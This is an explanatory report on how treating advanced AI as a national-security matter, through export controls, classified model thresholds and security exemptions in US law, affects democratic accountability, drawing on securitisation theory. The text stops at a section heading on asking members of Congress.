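# Treating Advanced AI as a National-Security Matter: Effects on Democratic Accountability

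## What do "securitisation" and "democratic accountability" mean?

Governments handle defence plans, ciphers and intelligence work through ministries and agencies that publish little and answer mostly to small groups of people with security clearances. They oversee schools, medicines and banks through open legislation, published regulations and courts open to the public. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) was developed largely in companies and universities, but governments increasingly describe it as a matter of national security, and security bodies have begun to handle some of it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) notes that in the United States, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the defence department, now take part in overseeing the technology.

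Moving decisions to security bodies may affect democracy very little, if those bodies answer for what they do in some other way, or it may affect it a great deal. To find out, one needs to be able to tell when an issue has come to be handled as a security matter, and whether the people who decide still have to answer to anybody. Scholars of international relations study the first under the name securitisation, and scholars of public administration study the second under the name accountability.

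### How an issue becomes a security issue

During the 1980s, many writers on security wanted to widen the subject beyond armies to include the environment, welfare and migration. Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), thought they had kept two premises of the establishment they criticised: that security exists regardless of what anyone says about it, and that more of it is always better. He proposed to look at what speakers do with the word. Saying something can itself be an act, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". Similarly, Wæver argued, a representative of the state who calls a development a security problem moves it into a special area and claims a right to use whatever means will stop it.

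The claim that an issue is a security matter has force because security, in this tradition, concerns survival. If a state might lose its sovereignty, every other question, such as the budget, minority rights or the rules on public tenders, can wait, because a state that lost its sovereignty could no longer decide any of them. Anyone who persuades others that an issue threatens the state's survival can therefore justify setting ordinary procedure aside.

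Wæver and Barry Buzan became the best-known members of what is now the Copenhagen School. With Jaap de Wilde, they developed the idea into a full framework in *Security* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they still required a security issue to be a matter of survival, but allowed that such issues could arise in any of five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal or political.

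Suppose a new respiratory virus appears in a mid-sized democracy, and for two months the health ministry runs the response. Then the prime minister declares on television that the virus threatens the nation's survival, and puts the national security council in charge. In the framework's terms, the prime minister is the *securitising actor*, the virus is the *threat*, and the nation is the *referent object*, which is what the speaker wants to protect. The broadcast is a *securitising move*, in which the prime minister asks for *extraordinary measures*: soldiers around two cities, vaccine contracts without tender, and secret case figures. The *audience* is the people whose agreement the prime minister needs.

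The broadcast alone does not securitise anything. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory by Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, quotes Buzan and his co-authors as holding that an issue is securitised "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". If the audience refuses, there has been only a failed securitising move, according to a textbook published by E-International Relations. The textbook places issues on a scale. A non-politicised issue has not reached public debate, as when a few hospital doctors have noticed some odd pneumonias. A politicised issue is on the public agenda, as when parliament argues about closing schools. An issue becomes securitised when the audience accepts both the threat and the unusual measures.

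None of this depends on how deadly the virus really is. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that a successful securitisation shows only that the portrayal persuaded people. A real danger can go unsecuritised and an imaginary one can be securitised, so calling an issue "securitised" does not accuse anyone of making it up. Wæver, whose slogan was "less security, more politics!", was still wary of the process. He thought that "power holders can always try to use the instrument" to gain control of an issue, and that nobody can easily prevent them from doing so for selfish ends.

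The theory is weak on the role of the audience. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is, by definition, a security problem when elites declare it to be one. Three years later the theory also required an audience to accept the claim, but *‘Securitization’ revisited* finds the criteria for acceptance vague. The argument has to gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and it is unclear how anybody would measure that. There may also be several audiences. The review cites Paul Roe's work on Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support but obtained Parliament's formal agreement, which was enough to go to war. The review therefore suggests looking for the "enabling audience", whose consent empowers somebody to act. That audience could be very small, since a minister may only have to convince a handful of officials if an old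 statute already grants the power.

### Security without speeches

Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans think the Copenhagen account overemphasises major speeches. Prime ministers seldom give them, and far more often a border agency buys a database or an official adds a box to a form. In *What's in an act?*, Huysmans calls these banal practices and devices "little security nothings", and argues that they bring about much of what the theory attributes to speech. For Bigo, security comes mostly from the daily decisions of bureaucrats and security professionals, and need not involve urgency or survival.

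In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) set out the position of Bigo's side. They argue that speeches work only under certain technical, material and historical conditions, which agencies competing for missions help to create. One of their examples is armies taking on counter-terrorism at home. Governments justify this as a response to an exceptional threat, but Balzacq and colleagues doubt that the old arrangement can simply return once the threat passes, because by then the professions have reorganised around the new one. The same process weakens a belief that they describe as central to democracy, that the law should tightly control contacts between domestic security services and the military and its intelligence arms.

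Philippe Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, calls the two positions the logic of exception and the logic of routine, and finds both incomplete. The exception view recognises securitisation only in dramatic moments, which leaves out gradual change. The routine view treats everything as patterned practice, which makes it hard to explain turning points or to distinguish security practices from others. Bourbeau would rather use both. A speech may come first and routines then entrench its result, or routines may come first and a speech later legitimise them. Either way, he argues, a country finds it hard to change course once it has started.

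Suppose that in the outbreak example, the health ministry had been passing hospital records to the intelligence service for weeks before the broadcast, under a data-sharing agreement that nobody debated. The exception camp would date the securitisation to the broadcast. The routine camp would say much of it had already happened through the data feed. The data feed is the harder case for accountability, because an audience that could reject a speech has no chance to reject an arrangement it has never heard of.

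### Threats and risks

Security talk also varies in what it asks for. Olaf Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separates speech about threats from speech about risks. A threat is a direct cause of harm, and the natural response is to defend against it. Risk talk concerns the conditions that make harm possible, and it leads to long-term precaution. von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann (2013), in *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?*, fill in the contrast. Threats are immediate, existential and often have a face, as the Soviet Union did. Risks are diffuse, uncertain and slow, and since nobody can eliminate them, policy tries to reduce them and to make the exposed thing more resilient. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, adapting a scheme by Rhinard and colleagues, set both beside ordinary politics:

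| | Threat-based securitisation | Risk-based securitisation | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm that endangers the existence of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something that people can measure, adapt and govern |
| What the speaker asks for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
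| What the description justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs |

Only one of the three columns includes secrecy. A health minister who describes the outbreak as a risk would ask for better ventilation in schools, a stock of masks and a permanent network of testing laboratories, and could do so publicly. The prime minister, who describes it as an attack on the nation, has a reason to classify the case figures.

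Scholars disagree about whether the politics of risk belongs under securitisation. Corry treats it as a separate kind of politics, with its own advantages and dangers. Von Lucke and colleagues place threat and risk at two ends of one scale within a broader notion of securitisation, and the term "risk-based securitisation" follows their usage. They also point out that the distinction easily collapses. If officials consider a "risk", such as a nuclear terror plot, so catastrophic that they must avoid it by any means, their precautions become as drastic as responses to a threat. Their examples include Guantanamo and extra-legal killings. The word "risk" in a policy document is therefore weak evidence of moderate treatment, and one has to look at the measures themselves.

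### Threats to everyone, and the way back to politics

So far the referent object has been a state. The Copenhagen School long held that most securitisation happens at this level, because states and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who invokes humanity as a whole struggles to find an audience. Buzan and Wæver revisited this view in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), examining how much lies between the level of states and that of the whole international system. *Macrosecuritisation* is securitisation with a referent object larger than a state, such as humanity. It can group many smaller securitisations around one central danger, but it can also conflict with them. In the outbreak, the head of an international health body warns that the virus endangers humanity and asks governments to pool their vaccines. The prime minister agrees that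 the virus is deadly and therefore buys up every dose for the nation. Humanity has no parliament that could give the health body a mandate or take it away.

*Desecuritisation* is the reverse process, in which an issue leaves security handling and returns to ordinary debate and law. Wæver developed the idea from the later Cold War in Europe. Communist governments treated almost any contact between their societies and the West as a danger to the state, and could use that claim to crush whatever came of it. West German politicians such as Willy Brandt tried to remove this justification by reassuring those governments about their survival. They hoped that trade, travel and human rights would then become matters for negotiation rather than existential threats. Wæver credits this policy with a softening that made later change possible. The end in 1989 came quickly and through a different process.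 The elites lost faith in themselves and nobody was willing to call the country to order, so the security speech act stopped working.

Parliament in the invented country might likewise refuse to renew the emergency powers and return responsibility for the virus to the health ministry. Or the soldiers might stop guarding the cordon because no one believes in it any more. The data feed to the intelligence service could continue in either case, if Bigo and his colleagues are right about routines. Wæver thinks reformers cannot politicise an issue while still talking about it in security terms. Anyone who hopes to keep a security programme and make it democratic disagrees with him.

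### Is there such a thing as "normal" politics?

This account depends on a contrast between normal and exceptional politics, and critics doubt that anyone can reliably separate the two. If a prime minister acts under a thirty-year-old emergencies act, with a vote in parliament and a judge available to review the decision, it is unclear whether the action is extraordinary. The same problem arises with climate change. The Copenhagen School concluded that attempts to securitise the climate had failed, because it saw no emergency measures. Other scholars thought they had succeeded simply because governments now discussed the climate at the highest level. Oels (2012) reports no evidence of undemocratic procedures in climate policy, which on the Copenhagen view means there is no cause for concern. The two sides disagree less about what governments did than about what counts as securitisation. *Securitisation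 and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) makes a related complaint, that the framework covers little beyond the moment when a dominant actor intervenes, although what counts as normal may have shifted long before then.

Defenders have a few replies. Bourbeau reports the argument that a standing security routine is an emergency that has become an institution, so the urgency remains but people have stopped mentioning it. Von Lucke and colleagues would relax the test to cover any measure that people would not otherwise accept as legitimate. Juha Vuori (2025) keeps the speech-act reading and argues that it can account for context while still holding people responsible for choosing to speak of security. The relaxed test looks the most usable of these, but it requires guessing what the public would have tolerated had nobody mentioned security.

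For the narrower question of accountability, it is enough to compare who could question the decision-maker before the issue was labelled a security matter with who can do so now. This avoids much of the difficulty, because it does not require deciding whether a measure counts as "exceptional".

### What it takes to be accountable

That question needs a definition of accountability, a word that is hard to define because everybody approves of it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces it to bookkeeping under William I, who in 1085 made the landowners of England render a count of what they held. Now rulers account to the ruled. Bovens complains that modern writers use the term so broadly, to cover transparency, fairness, efficiency and good government in general, that no one could establish whether a given official is accountable. He narrows it to a relation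 in which an *actor*, such as a minister or an agency, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*. The forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later treatment, sorts this relation into three steps, and they make a convenient measure:

1. The actor informs the forum of what it did and why.
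2. The forum questions the actor and judges the conduct.
3. Consequences may follow.

People most readily drop the third part, the possibility of consequences, and some scholars would settle for reporting and debate. Bovens insists on it because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. The forum need not punish anyone, and the consequences need not be legal penalties. A minister may have to resign, a parliament may block a decision, or a career may collapse publicly, as European commissioner Edith Cresson's did after allegations of nepotism.

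Several useful practices do not count as accountability. Publishing documents does not, because nobody in particular has to read them or can demand an answer; Bovens regards open government as a prerequisite that gives forums the information they need. Consulting interested groups beforehand does not count either, because it lacks justification, judgement and consequences. A government that gives a company orders controls it, but the company is accountable to the government only if it must explain itself and the government can judge the explanation. Such control also does not establish whether the government answers to anyone for its orders.

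Bovens describes several kinds of forum, some of which form a chain in a parliamentary democracy. Voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, with civil servants answering to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters at the next election. Courts are outside this chain and judge by legal standards, so legal accountability is the least ambiguous form. Auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen examine spending and administration. The press is an informal forum whose main sanction is publicity. Bovens also includes professional bodies and civic groups, though he doubts whether civic groups can always judge and sanction. The forums that matter most for democratic accountability are voters, the legislature, the courts, auditors and inspectors, and the press.

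These forms of accountability depend on one another. An auditor can usually expose waste, but stopping it takes a parliament willing to put pressure on a minister. Large organisations also create what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who made it. Secrecy presumably makes this worse.

Bovens's definition does not require the forum to meet in public. A closed intelligence committee that can summon officials, question them and cut their budget therefore counts as an accountability forum. That accountability is democratic only if the committee can tell voters enough for them to judge the committee's own work.

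The rest of this report judges accountability by these three parts, starting with the outbreak. While the health ministry was in charge, it published case figures every week, so voters and reporters knew roughly what the minister knew. A parliamentary committee questioned the minister in open session, a court heard a challenge to the quarantine rules, and auditors reviewed the mask contracts. The minister could have lost the job over any of it. After the broadcast, the figures are secret. Nine cleared members of parliament hear the security council in a closed room, where they can ask hard questions but cannot tell their colleagues what they learned. The court still sits, and the government gives it a sealed statement that the cordon is necessary. The auditors are not cleared to read the vaccine contracts.

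The prime minister still has to face an election, so the third part of the measure formally still holds. But voters have lost most of the information they need to decide whether to impose that consequence. The nine members have the information but can do little with it outside the room. Some of the secrecy may be justified even so. If people are desperate enough to raid a vaccine convoy, for example, its route should stay secret. It is harder to see how hiding the cost of the vaccine makes the country safer.

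## Has advanced AI been turned into a security issue?

Much of the writing on AI and national security assumes that governments have securitised AI. Only a few researchers have tried to measure this, and they have mostly measured language: who calls AI a threat, who calls it a risk, and whom they want to protect from it. Securitisation usually starts with language, so their results are a sensible starting point, but finding out whether anyone gained new powers requires looking at laws and orders.

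### Threat talk and risk talk in the United States

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 speech acts, meaning documents and public statements from people or bodies with enough authority to influence how others see AI. The speech acts came from the US government, American scientific and technical organisations and experts, and CNN and *The New York Times*. To find the government documents, they searched the websites of executive departments for texts that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They then tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "threat", "regulation" or "militarization", and recorded how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

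The label "security" was applied 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, far more often than "threat" (383) or "adversary" (255). These totals mean little by themselves, because the search was for documents about security and risk. It is more informative to look at which labels appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times. The texts seem to contain two fairly distinct vocabularies, one for managing dangers through rules and one for facing armed rivals.

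Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as threat-based securitisation, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI as mostly risk-based. The commission was a temporary body that Congress set up in 2018 to advise it and the president. In its report, which they cite as the interim report of November 2019, they counted 696 references to China. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of their codings of the report and "regulation" 3.34%. In the executive order, "militarization" made up 1.60%, "regulation" 20.32% and "risk" 42.24%.

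They offer two explanations for why some documents treat AI as a threat and others as a risk. Defence and security bodies may describe AI as a threat because their job is to deal with threats. Or the difference may be political, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They consider the political explanation inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on AI in federal agencies reads more like risk management.

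The first explanation fits their data better. The document with the highest "militarization" figure they report, 43.7%, is *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 briefing by the Congressional Research Service, a non-partisan office that explains subjects to members of Congress. A briefing on military AI has to discuss the military. Such a briefing helps accountability by the standards of the previous section, because it gives legislators information they can use to question the executive. A high score can therefore mean that an author is asking for exceptional measures, or only that the author is describing what the armed forces do.

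A low score can also mislead. Biden's order had little military language, but he used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. Congress passed that law in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the requirement is not unusual, since drug companies and aircraft makers also report to regulators, and they think ordinary politics could have produced it. But they think a regime in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI system above a certain capability would probably need securitisation first.

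Two of the 25 speech acts contained no security language of either kind. In one, a 2024 State Department event, Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke about AI and sustainable development.

### Whom the scientists want to protect

Scientists and technical experts mostly named a different referent object, humanity as a whole. In three statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior researchers, warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and asked for international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this risk-based macrosecuritisation, because the signatories wanted governments to manage the danger through institutions and did not ask for emergency powers. They classify the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 as threat-based, because it referred to extinction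 and compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Even commentators who rejected talk of extinction usually described the risks they accepted as risks to everybody.

A minority named the nation or its allies. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner spoke for the "free world" against China. Project 2025, a programme compiled by conservative American think tanks, called for ending help to the Chinese Communist Party's AI efforts.

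People who want to protect humanity from advanced AI have to ask national governments to do it. Officials can accept that the technology is dangerous but decide that the danger is China getting it first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that protecting humanity and protecting the nation sometimes coincide. For example, if Washington made companies guard their models against Chinese theft, this would also keep the models from terrorists.

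Companies also use security language, often to ask for less government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects responses that AI companies sent to the Trump administration as it prepared its 2025 AI Action Plan. Amazon argued that "technological dynamism and open markets" would do the most for the country's economy and security. In the standard theory, a speaker invokes security to get permission for unusual controls. The theory does not fit this case very well, because the speaker invokes security to avoid controls that a legislature might otherwise adopt in the normal way.

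### Europe, China and the meaning of "safety"

The American study cannot show whether other governments talk about AI in the same way. Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China to find out why governments that use the same words, such as "safety" and "risk", end up with such different rules. Their paper, *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, covers texts dated 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

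Guo and Zhang turned each set of texts into a network of terms. A computer moves a fifteen-word window through the text and records which terms appear in it together. It then scores each pair from −1 to 1 by comparing how often the two terms share a window with how often they would by chance, and links pairs that appear together more often than chance would predict. A term with links to many others has high *degree centrality*, and Guo and Zhang take such terms to be what a government sees as the problem. They use *eigenvector centrality*, which gives extra weight to links with well-connected terms, to find the procedures or sectors through which a government acts.

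| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, "safety" or "security" (0.286) |
| Terms with the most influential links | "conformity assessment", "notified body" | "education", "employment", "finance" | "generative synthesis", "labelling" |
| Closest companion of "safety" | "health" (0.517) | "robustness" (0.383) | "stability" (0.242) |

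Guo and Zhang conclude that each government has fitted AI into an existing *institutional logic*, a settled pattern of rules and assumptions about how to govern. The EU treats AI as a product that must be certified before sale, much like a medical device. The United States treats it as an engineered system whose failures each sector manages for itself. China treats it as infrastructure on which social order depends, so it supervises what the systems produce. The three governments may therefore agree on a sentence about "AI safety" while each regulates something different, a problem Guo and Zhang call *structural incommensurability*.

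The European result looks solid, since "health" occurs 83 times in the EU texts and is near "safety" in most of them. The American result is much weaker. Guo and Zhang use a fifteen-word window, so a word that occurs once falls into fifteen windows, and fifteen is the figure they report for both "robustness" and "reliability". Their finding that Americans understand safety as engineering performance therefore appears to rest on a single mention of each word. "Finance", one of the three terms that supposedly show where American power over AI lies, occurs only six times.

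The choice of texts is a bigger problem for this question. Biden's order is the only American document that Guo and Zhang name. In their US collection, "automated system" occurs 209 times and "security" 25 times, which suggests that it has few documents from the Pentagon or export-control officials. They also assume that all three governments have securitised AI, and then ask what happened next. Their networks describe civilian AI policy, where American officials wrote about schools, jobs and banks.

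Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, examined official Chinese statements and argued that the central government was securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This is an unusual use of a securitising move, because Communist Party leaders hardly need anyone's permission to set normal procedure aside. They do need provinces and companies to put money and effort into a national project. Zeng traced the message's appeal to old anxieties about technological backwardness, the party's concern for its own survival and rivalry with the great powers. He also thought securitising AI might turn policy inward and damage the industry it was supposed to strengthen.

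The Chinese government called AI a "major strategic opportunity" in its 2017 plan, years before ChatGPT appeared (Bartley, 2025, *China's AI Development Trajectory*). According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), after ChatGPT appeared Beijing worried about both falling behind and losing ideological control, so it regulated generative AI while promoting its own. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed Americans. This evidence on China agrees with Guo and Zhang's picture, though theirs needs a caveat because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and a network built on it will merge the two whatever officials meant.

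### What would count as success

English does not clearly separate safety from security either. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score 91 policy documents from 0 to 100 on how close their wording came to each of five goals, including national security and "safety and security". The twenty documents chosen as examples of safety policy averaged 53.3 on safety and 54.7 on national security. The AI Act, a law about products and rights, scored 52.89 on national security. Much of the overlap comes from cybersecurity, which belongs to both goals. Carvão and colleagues add that their scores show only that a topic is present, and that a clause exempting something from a rule can score as high as one imposing the rule.

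The studies show that security talk about AI is common and varies with the speaker, but they cannot show that an audience accepted it. Surveys of the relevant audiences are rare. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and the Future of Life Institute asked national security practitioners about AI in a survey that *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes as the first of its kind.

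One can look at procedure instead. A securitising move has succeeded, at least with whoever had to approve it, if it leads to one of three changes:

- *New powers.* Officials can do something to AI developers or their products, on security grounds, that they could not or did not do before.
- *Moved responsibilities.* A defence, intelligence or national security body takes over work that a civilian one did, or would normally do.
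- *Lowered publicity.* Officials keep secret a rule, threshold or decision that they would otherwise have published.

This test leaves out a good deal that people call securitisation. An army that buys AI is doing what armies do with any useful technology, and a commission that writes about China has only written about China. These US steps since 2018 do meet it:

- **August 2018:** Congress gave the Commerce Department a permanent power to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" for national security.
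- **February 2019:** Trump ordered the national security adviser to organise a plan, which officials could classify, to protect the American lead in AI.
- **January 2020:** The Commerce Department began to require export licences for certain AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images.
- **August 2022:** The department told the chip designer Nvidia by letter, without a published rule, that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China.
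- **October 2022:** The department published broad controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **October 2023:** Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report to the department.
- **October 2024:** Biden signed a national security memorandum with a classified annex and told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models for cyber threats.
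- **January 2025:** The Commerce Department extended export licensing to the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning the numbers that a model learns in training.
- **June 2026:** Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which a classified process sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
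- **June 2026:** Trump told security agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported.
- **June 2026:** Two leading American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.
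- **October 2026:** The administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, pointed out.

Most of these steps gave officials a new power or put an old one to a new use, and about half also reduced what was made public. The secrecy is far from total, since anyone can read and criticise the October 2022 controls and both presidents' orders. But the measures have come to cover more. Until 2022 they applied to goods and software leaving the country. In 2023 they began to cover what companies did at home, and in 2026 they extended to models that the public was already using.

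Hardly any of the steps needed a new audience to agree. Congress had granted the main powers in 1950 and 2018, before most of its members had heard of large language models, and a president or a department could then act alone. The enabling audience was therefore very small, which helps explain why no single speech or vote marks the change.

Trump has reversed some of these measures. He revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in May his administration dropped the controls on model weights. Neither decision looks much like desecuritisation, since his officials still spoke of AI as a contest with China and objected mainly to the burden on American companies. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that such rules are unstable because the US government has set thresholds by computing power without a settled definition of what it means to turn AI into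 a weapon. Whoever is in charge can therefore easily renegotiate the thresholds, and the debate shifts from security to industry.

### How far it has gone

Chips are the clearest case. The US government decides on security grounds who may buy the most advanced ones, and has done so under presidents of both parties. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, are now partly treated the same way because of their capabilities in cyberattacks. Sources disagree about how far this treatment goes. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary of the June order, describes the framework as voluntary, while Conner writes of a de facto licensing system. If Conner is right, the United States has come close to the kind of regime that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells thought only securitisation could produce.

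Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, goes further and writes that Washington has not nationalised AI companies but has "reclassified their outputs". She is referring to many small arrangements, such as early access to new models for federal agencies and regular talks between executives and security officials. The routine school would expect securitisation to happen this way. Her claim may be right about frontier models, but it is too strong for AI in general. Companies still sell most of their models to anyone who will pay, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian testing unit, is still in the Commerce Department.

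In the United States, mainly presidents and the Commerce Department have turned advanced AI into a security issue, using powers from Congress and arguments from the security commission, some companies and a few experts. In China, the central government has led this change. Guo and Zhang's evidence suggests that the European Union has mostly written product law instead.

Much AI policy has stayed in ordinary politics. The American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University counted 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions in Congress and the state legislatures between 2023 and April 2025. Carvão and colleagues, who cite this count, score Colorado's AI law as mainly about civil rights. In the Senate, a Judiciary subcommittee held six public hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, including one on journalism and one on election deepfakes. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the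 Governance of AI*, analysed all fifteen hours of testimony. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry, and Leach found that participants dismissed some approaches to regulation as unworkable or even anti-American. But senators asked their questions in public, and anyone could watch the recordings afterwards.

By the autumn of 2026, Congress was debating who should govern frontier AI. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Kristoffersen (2026) wrote that the word "cybersecurity" could replace reasoning about hard policy choices in that debate. These choices are hard partly because a model that passes the classified threshold for cyberattacks may also be one that a hospital uses to draft letters or a school uses to plan lessons. When two such models went offline in June, every kind of user lost access.

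## How does a security label take decisions away from public scrutiny?

People who want to know why the US government did something can usually request records, comment on a rule before it takes effect, sue, or persuade a legislator to hold a hearing. A hospital that lost its AI software in June 2026 might have wanted to try all four. American law restricts each when national security is involved. The restrictions come from separate statutes, court decisions and presidential orders, mostly written before anyone thought of regulating AI. They affect different accountability forums, and some require secrecy, but many only permit it.

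### Getting the records

Presidents write most of the rules for classifying information. The current ones are in Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The order's text is in *Classified National Security Information* (2009), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the unit of the National Archives that supervises the classification system.

Officials may classify information only if it meets four conditions. Someone with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced for them. The information must fall into one of eight categories. The official must reasonably expect its release to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. One category is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security",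 and another includes the capabilities of systems. A government test of how well a model breaks into computer networks easily fits both. A company's own test of the same model normally does not qualify, because the company ran it for itself. The company could therefore publish its score while the government classified the score from its own test.

If the official who classifies information cannot set an earlier date for declassification, it stays classified for ten years, and the official can extend this to 25. If officials classified a threshold for dangerous AI models in 2026, it could easily stay secret until 2036, when it would be mostly of historical interest.

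The order also has rules against excessive secrecy. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to avoid embarrassment. If they have "significant doubt" about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. But under the order, this last rule gives nobody a right to go to court, and a president can delete it. George W. Bush did so in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and Obama's order restored it. An agency head may release properly classified information when the public interest outweighs the damage, but courts cannot review that decision either.

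Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular document for declassification and can eventually appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reported that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 is the better-known way to get records. Of its nine exemptions, the first covers properly classified material, and another covers records protected by a different statute. One such statute, passed in 1959, lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, classified or not. If the president moves a task from the Commerce Department to the NSA, the public can lose access to records that nobody has classified. The Commerce Department can also withhold some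 records, including trade secrets that companies have given it.

Under Obama's order, an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified. It can classify a document after someone has asked for it, as long as a senior official is personally involved. It can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive. Since 1974, judges have been able to read withheld documents in private and decide whether officials classified them properly, but they usually defer to the agency's account of the harm disclosure would cause. Voters and reporters mainly lose information, which also makes it hard for them to ask good questions.

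### Commenting on rules and going to court

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it and justify the final version in writing. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

Congress exempted rules from the notice-and-comment procedure to the extent that they involve "a military or foreign affairs function". When an agency uses the exemption, companies, associations and private citizens lose their chance to question it before it decides, and judges have no published objections and answers to read. The agency can still choose to ask for comments.

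Officials can also avoid the rulemaking procedure by not making a binding rule. The White House described the review of frontier models in its June 2026 order as voluntary and ruled out a licensing requirement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that a mandatory scheme would have needed authority from Congress, and the order did not invoke any. The need for that authority limits presidential power, but the voluntary approach let agencies and AI developers design the framework between them, without a public proposal or an obligation to answer anyone else's objections.

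Export controls are more thoroughly exempt. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 removed most export-control decisions from the rulemaking procedure and from the part of the 1946 act that lets people challenge unreasonable agency decisions in court. The exemption covers published rules as well as orders to a single company. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but it generally cannot win by showing that the decision was poorly reasoned, which is the obvious argument to make in most areas of regulation.

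Even here officials have some choice. When the Commerce Department restricted chip exports in October 2022, it put the controls into effect within two weeks and invited comments afterwards. The 2018 act does require a comment period for one kind of decision, identifying "emerging and foundational technologies". Congress evidently thought the public could discuss which technologies were sensitive without disclosing the technologies themselves.

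If a case does reach court, the government may say the case cannot go ahead safely. The *state secrets privilege* allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, even if the other side needs the evidence to win. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 during a test of secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians who died sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Court accepted the refusal without reading the report, and the widows settled for less than a lower court had awarded them. Decades later, after the Air Force declassified the report, a victim's daughter found it. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance, but not the workings of the secret equipment. When the families tried to reopen the case, the courts refused,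 reasoning that details about the aircraft might have been sensitive in 1953.

The privilege can take away all three parts of accountability at once. The claimant does not get the evidence, the judge might not examine it, and a case that depends on it can end as a result. The head of a department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege before it can apply.

Judges often defer to the executive on security even when nobody claims the state secrets privilege, but they do not always need secret evidence to decide a case. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the government submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership using only the public record. It gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about China, but TikTok could at least read and answer the evidence the Court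 relied on.

### Asking a member of Congress

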